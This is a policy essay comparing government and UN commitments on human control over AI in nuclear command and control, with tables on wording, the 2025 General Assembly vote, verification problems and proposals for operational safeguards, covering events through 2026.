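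India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. That phrase could cover decisions to raise an alert or move warheads, as well as to use them. Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the "informing and executing" wording, so support for the broader line is not exclusively Western.

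The table shows which stages each text covers on its plainest reading.

| Text | Operative words | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "informing and executing" | Yes, if critical | Yes, by implication | Yes, if critical |
| United States, 2026 | "informing and executing" | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
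| US defense act, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| United States and China, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| China, 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" | Unclear | Yes, by implication | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | "a decisive role" | Unclear | Yes, by implication | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
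| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The 2025 General Assembly resolution

The last row refers to the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on December 1, 2025. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they use AI. Read literally, the demand covers more tasks than most of the national statements do, including message routing and any maintenance software inside NC3.

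But the Assembly asked for less at each stage than the United States had promised. "Oversight" could mean no more than a human on the loop. The resolution is specific only about launch, where it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions are also not legally binding.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that 118 countries voted in favor, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee had voted almost the same way that autumn, with 115 in favor, 8 against and 44 abstentions.

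France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but not for improving warning or communications. In the same statement, the three governments repeated their own "informing and executing" commitment, so they voted against a text that was in some ways weaker than their own policy.

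Mennesson and Harjani suggest that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a nonbinding resolution can create. The American vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports this explanation. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 resolution, saying that it risked leading to a "global governance regime" for AI (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

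The other objections were about the forum and the scope. As Mennesson and Harjani summarize them, Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan said the text ignored risks outside NC3, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and what they disclose. Pakistan's point about scope is strong, because a conventional targeting tool can threaten nuclear forces without being part of any state's NC3.

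Some countries without nuclear weapons also had reservations, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but said the text did not address what is distinctive about human control in the nuclear field, or explain concretely how the follow-up work should proceed. Egypt also voted in favor, but its delegate regretted that Mexico, which led the drafting, had made the text much less ambitious in order to attract the nuclear powers, who had "still elected to turn their back".

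### Diplomacy in 2026

The NPT review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The conference could have produced a common text on human control, since the American and Russian reports had both addressed the subject and France's had repeated the 2022 commitment. Without one, the separate national promises remain the main commitments by the nuclear-weapon states.

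New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February with no replacement. In July the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned specifically about AI in nuclear command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty's members can pass resolutions supporting a common rule, but the nuclear-armed states that would have to follow it have so far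 preferred to write their own.

### Why governments prefer a line at launch

Governments give up very little by promising to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, because leaders generally want to make that choice themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to ever delegate launch to machines. The Soviet interest in automatic triggers and the war-game teams that automated launch suggest that this prediction is too confident, but it fits the incentives of most leaders outside a desperate crisis. Perry World House says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch by itself, but have not formally renounced such systems.

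Governments would give up more by drawing the line at an earlier task, because militaries want AI there. In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission of analyzing vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A government that banned AI from warning assessment would lose any improvement it might bring, before knowing how large that improvement was. Perry World House notes that states like to keep their options open when they begin adopting a technology.

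Governments can also agree more easily on the launch decision than on warning and planning. Every nuclear-armed country must have some way to decide to use its weapons, but countries organize those other tasks differently and reveal little about them. Two governments can promise human control over the launch decision without telling each other how information reaches the person who makes it.

Russia objects to more detailed language on legal grounds. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it supported human control over weapons that use AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role". States could fix this by negotiating definitions, which Russia could propose.

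### What a line at launch would allow

Critics of the launch line most often object that a government could obey it and still let AI shape almost everything about the decision to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes many ways this could happen. In his 2026 editorial, Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that an algorithm could write the options that commanders choose from under pressure, and leave out more creative solutions.

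The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that none of the main international efforts dealt adequately with AI in decision support. SIPRI (2025) calls for future talks to specify how much human control each use requires and to set clear red lines. Whether the arrangements described in earlier sections would be allowed can depend on which of the two main wordings is applied.

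| Arrangement | Human control over "the decision" | Human in the loop for "informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone assesses an attack, then a president approves the strike it recommends | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Missile detection with a human on the loop | Allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Arguable, since the president chose the response in advance | Not allowed |
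| Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | Arguable, since officers in a bunker make the last decision | Doubtful, since sensors alone detect the explosion |
| A mislabeled photograph reaches the president's briefing after people approve each step | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row shows a serious weakness in the narrow wording. A leader who switched on an automatic launch system could say that a human had made the decision when switching it on. In the scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz gave British participants, Putin could have claimed the same about a computer used to protect Russia's conquest of Estonia. A promise meant to exclude automated launch should therefore require a person to decide after the attack has been detected, using information about that attack.

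As the last row shows, even the broader wording requires only that a person be involved at each critical step, not that the person have time to think or independent evidence to compare with the AI's answer. Tao's experiment showed that a person can make the final decision and still follow mistaken AI advice.

The narrow line still has some use despite these criticisms. Automated launch is the use analysts most want to prevent, and a public promise would make it more embarrassing for a government to build such a system. But under the narrow line, critics of earlier uses have to show that each one is dangerous. Shanahan would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear operations, so a military would instead have to show that a use is safe enough before adopting it.

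### Could anyone verify an earlier line?

There is little sign that the launch line is easier to verify than other lines, so verification gives governments little additional reason to prefer it. Inspectors who watched a missile crew practice a launch could confirm that two people had to act, but not whether an automatic route also existed. Even former Soviet officials disagreed about whether Perimeter had an automatic route in service.

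Verifying a limit on AI in warning assessment would be at least as hard. Visiting officers could watch an exercise and see whether staff received satellite and radar data separately before anyone combined them. That would be useful because separate data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the visitors could not see whether the same AI model had processed both sets of data before the staff saw them, or whether the staff would work the same way in a crisis.

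No nuclear power is likely to let inspectors examine the software itself, because they would also learn how to attack the system. Even inspectors who were given access could miss a violation. If one of the roughly 250 systems in American NC3 contained a prohibited AI program, inspectors who examined 25 systems at random would have only a 10% chance of finding it, assuming they would recognize it. The owner could also install new software the day after the inspection.

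A ban that extended to intelligence sorting or maintenance would be the hardest to check, because those tasks use ordinary computers in many offices and software much like what companies use. It would also be hard to justify, since the same tools have clear benefits when their output isn't used for urgent decisions.

How much verification matters depends on whom a limit protects. A country that keeps unreliable AI out of its own warning system reduces its own risk of starting a war by mistake, so it has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody checks. Promising not to use AI to track a rival's mobile missiles, however, means giving up a military advantage, which gives a country a reason to cheat. Unverified promises are therefore more credible for warning assessment than for missile tracking. Even so, a government might break a promise about warning because it believed that its AI made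 warning safer.

### Proposals for making human control operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority will be meaningful only if security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. Several proposals from 2026 describe what those safeguards might be.

Kimball first wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, either through coordinated statements or, preferably, in a binding agreement. Technical talks on the firebreaks described earlier would follow. He would also require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, and would have independent auditors check that they follow best practices.

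Reporting can cover every task, including those that governments cannot agree to ban. The General Assembly's resolution already asks nuclear-armed states to share some of this information voluntarily, as far as national security allows. But states might reveal weaknesses by reporting honestly, and rivals might not believe a reassuring report.

Audits are more realistic inside a country than between countries. Congress's auditors examined NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms and published a report on them in 1981, so a secret system can face some outside scrutiny. A similar audit of AI could check whether officers see separate sensor data and have time to question the software. It would reassure American officials and the public more than it would reassure Moscow, which would have to trust American auditors. Countries without an independent legislature or auditor would find even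 a domestic audit like this hard to carry out.

Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Neither proposal is specific to AI, but the first might limit the damage from an AI error more than any rule about software would, because leaders would have time to discover that a warning was false.

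A government could also make its existing promise more precise without negotiating. It could publish a list of the steps it considers critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, such as assessing a warning, preparing options and sending an order. For each step, it could say whether a person must see evidence that the AI has not already interpreted. The list could omit technical details and still give other governments something definite to copy or criticize.

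Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept, in the near term and later. It argues that cooperation may be more promising on AI in nuclear forces than in other parts of arms control, because concern about AI safety has created political momentum. It also argues that agreements can keep up with AI because militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply while they were still deciding how to use AI. It adds that much of the testing practice for AI comes from companies and is partly public, so it would be easier to write into an agreement than practices from classified programs.

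The argument about pace is stronger for warning centers, where replacing equipment takes years, than for staff work, where officers can start using a new language model as soon as it is available on their network. China has accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statements collected by the Arms Control Association do not show that it has accepted the "informing and executing" wording. Extending the 2024 understanding to warning assessment would therefore require a new commitment from China, while the United States would mostly be repeating a promise it has already made.
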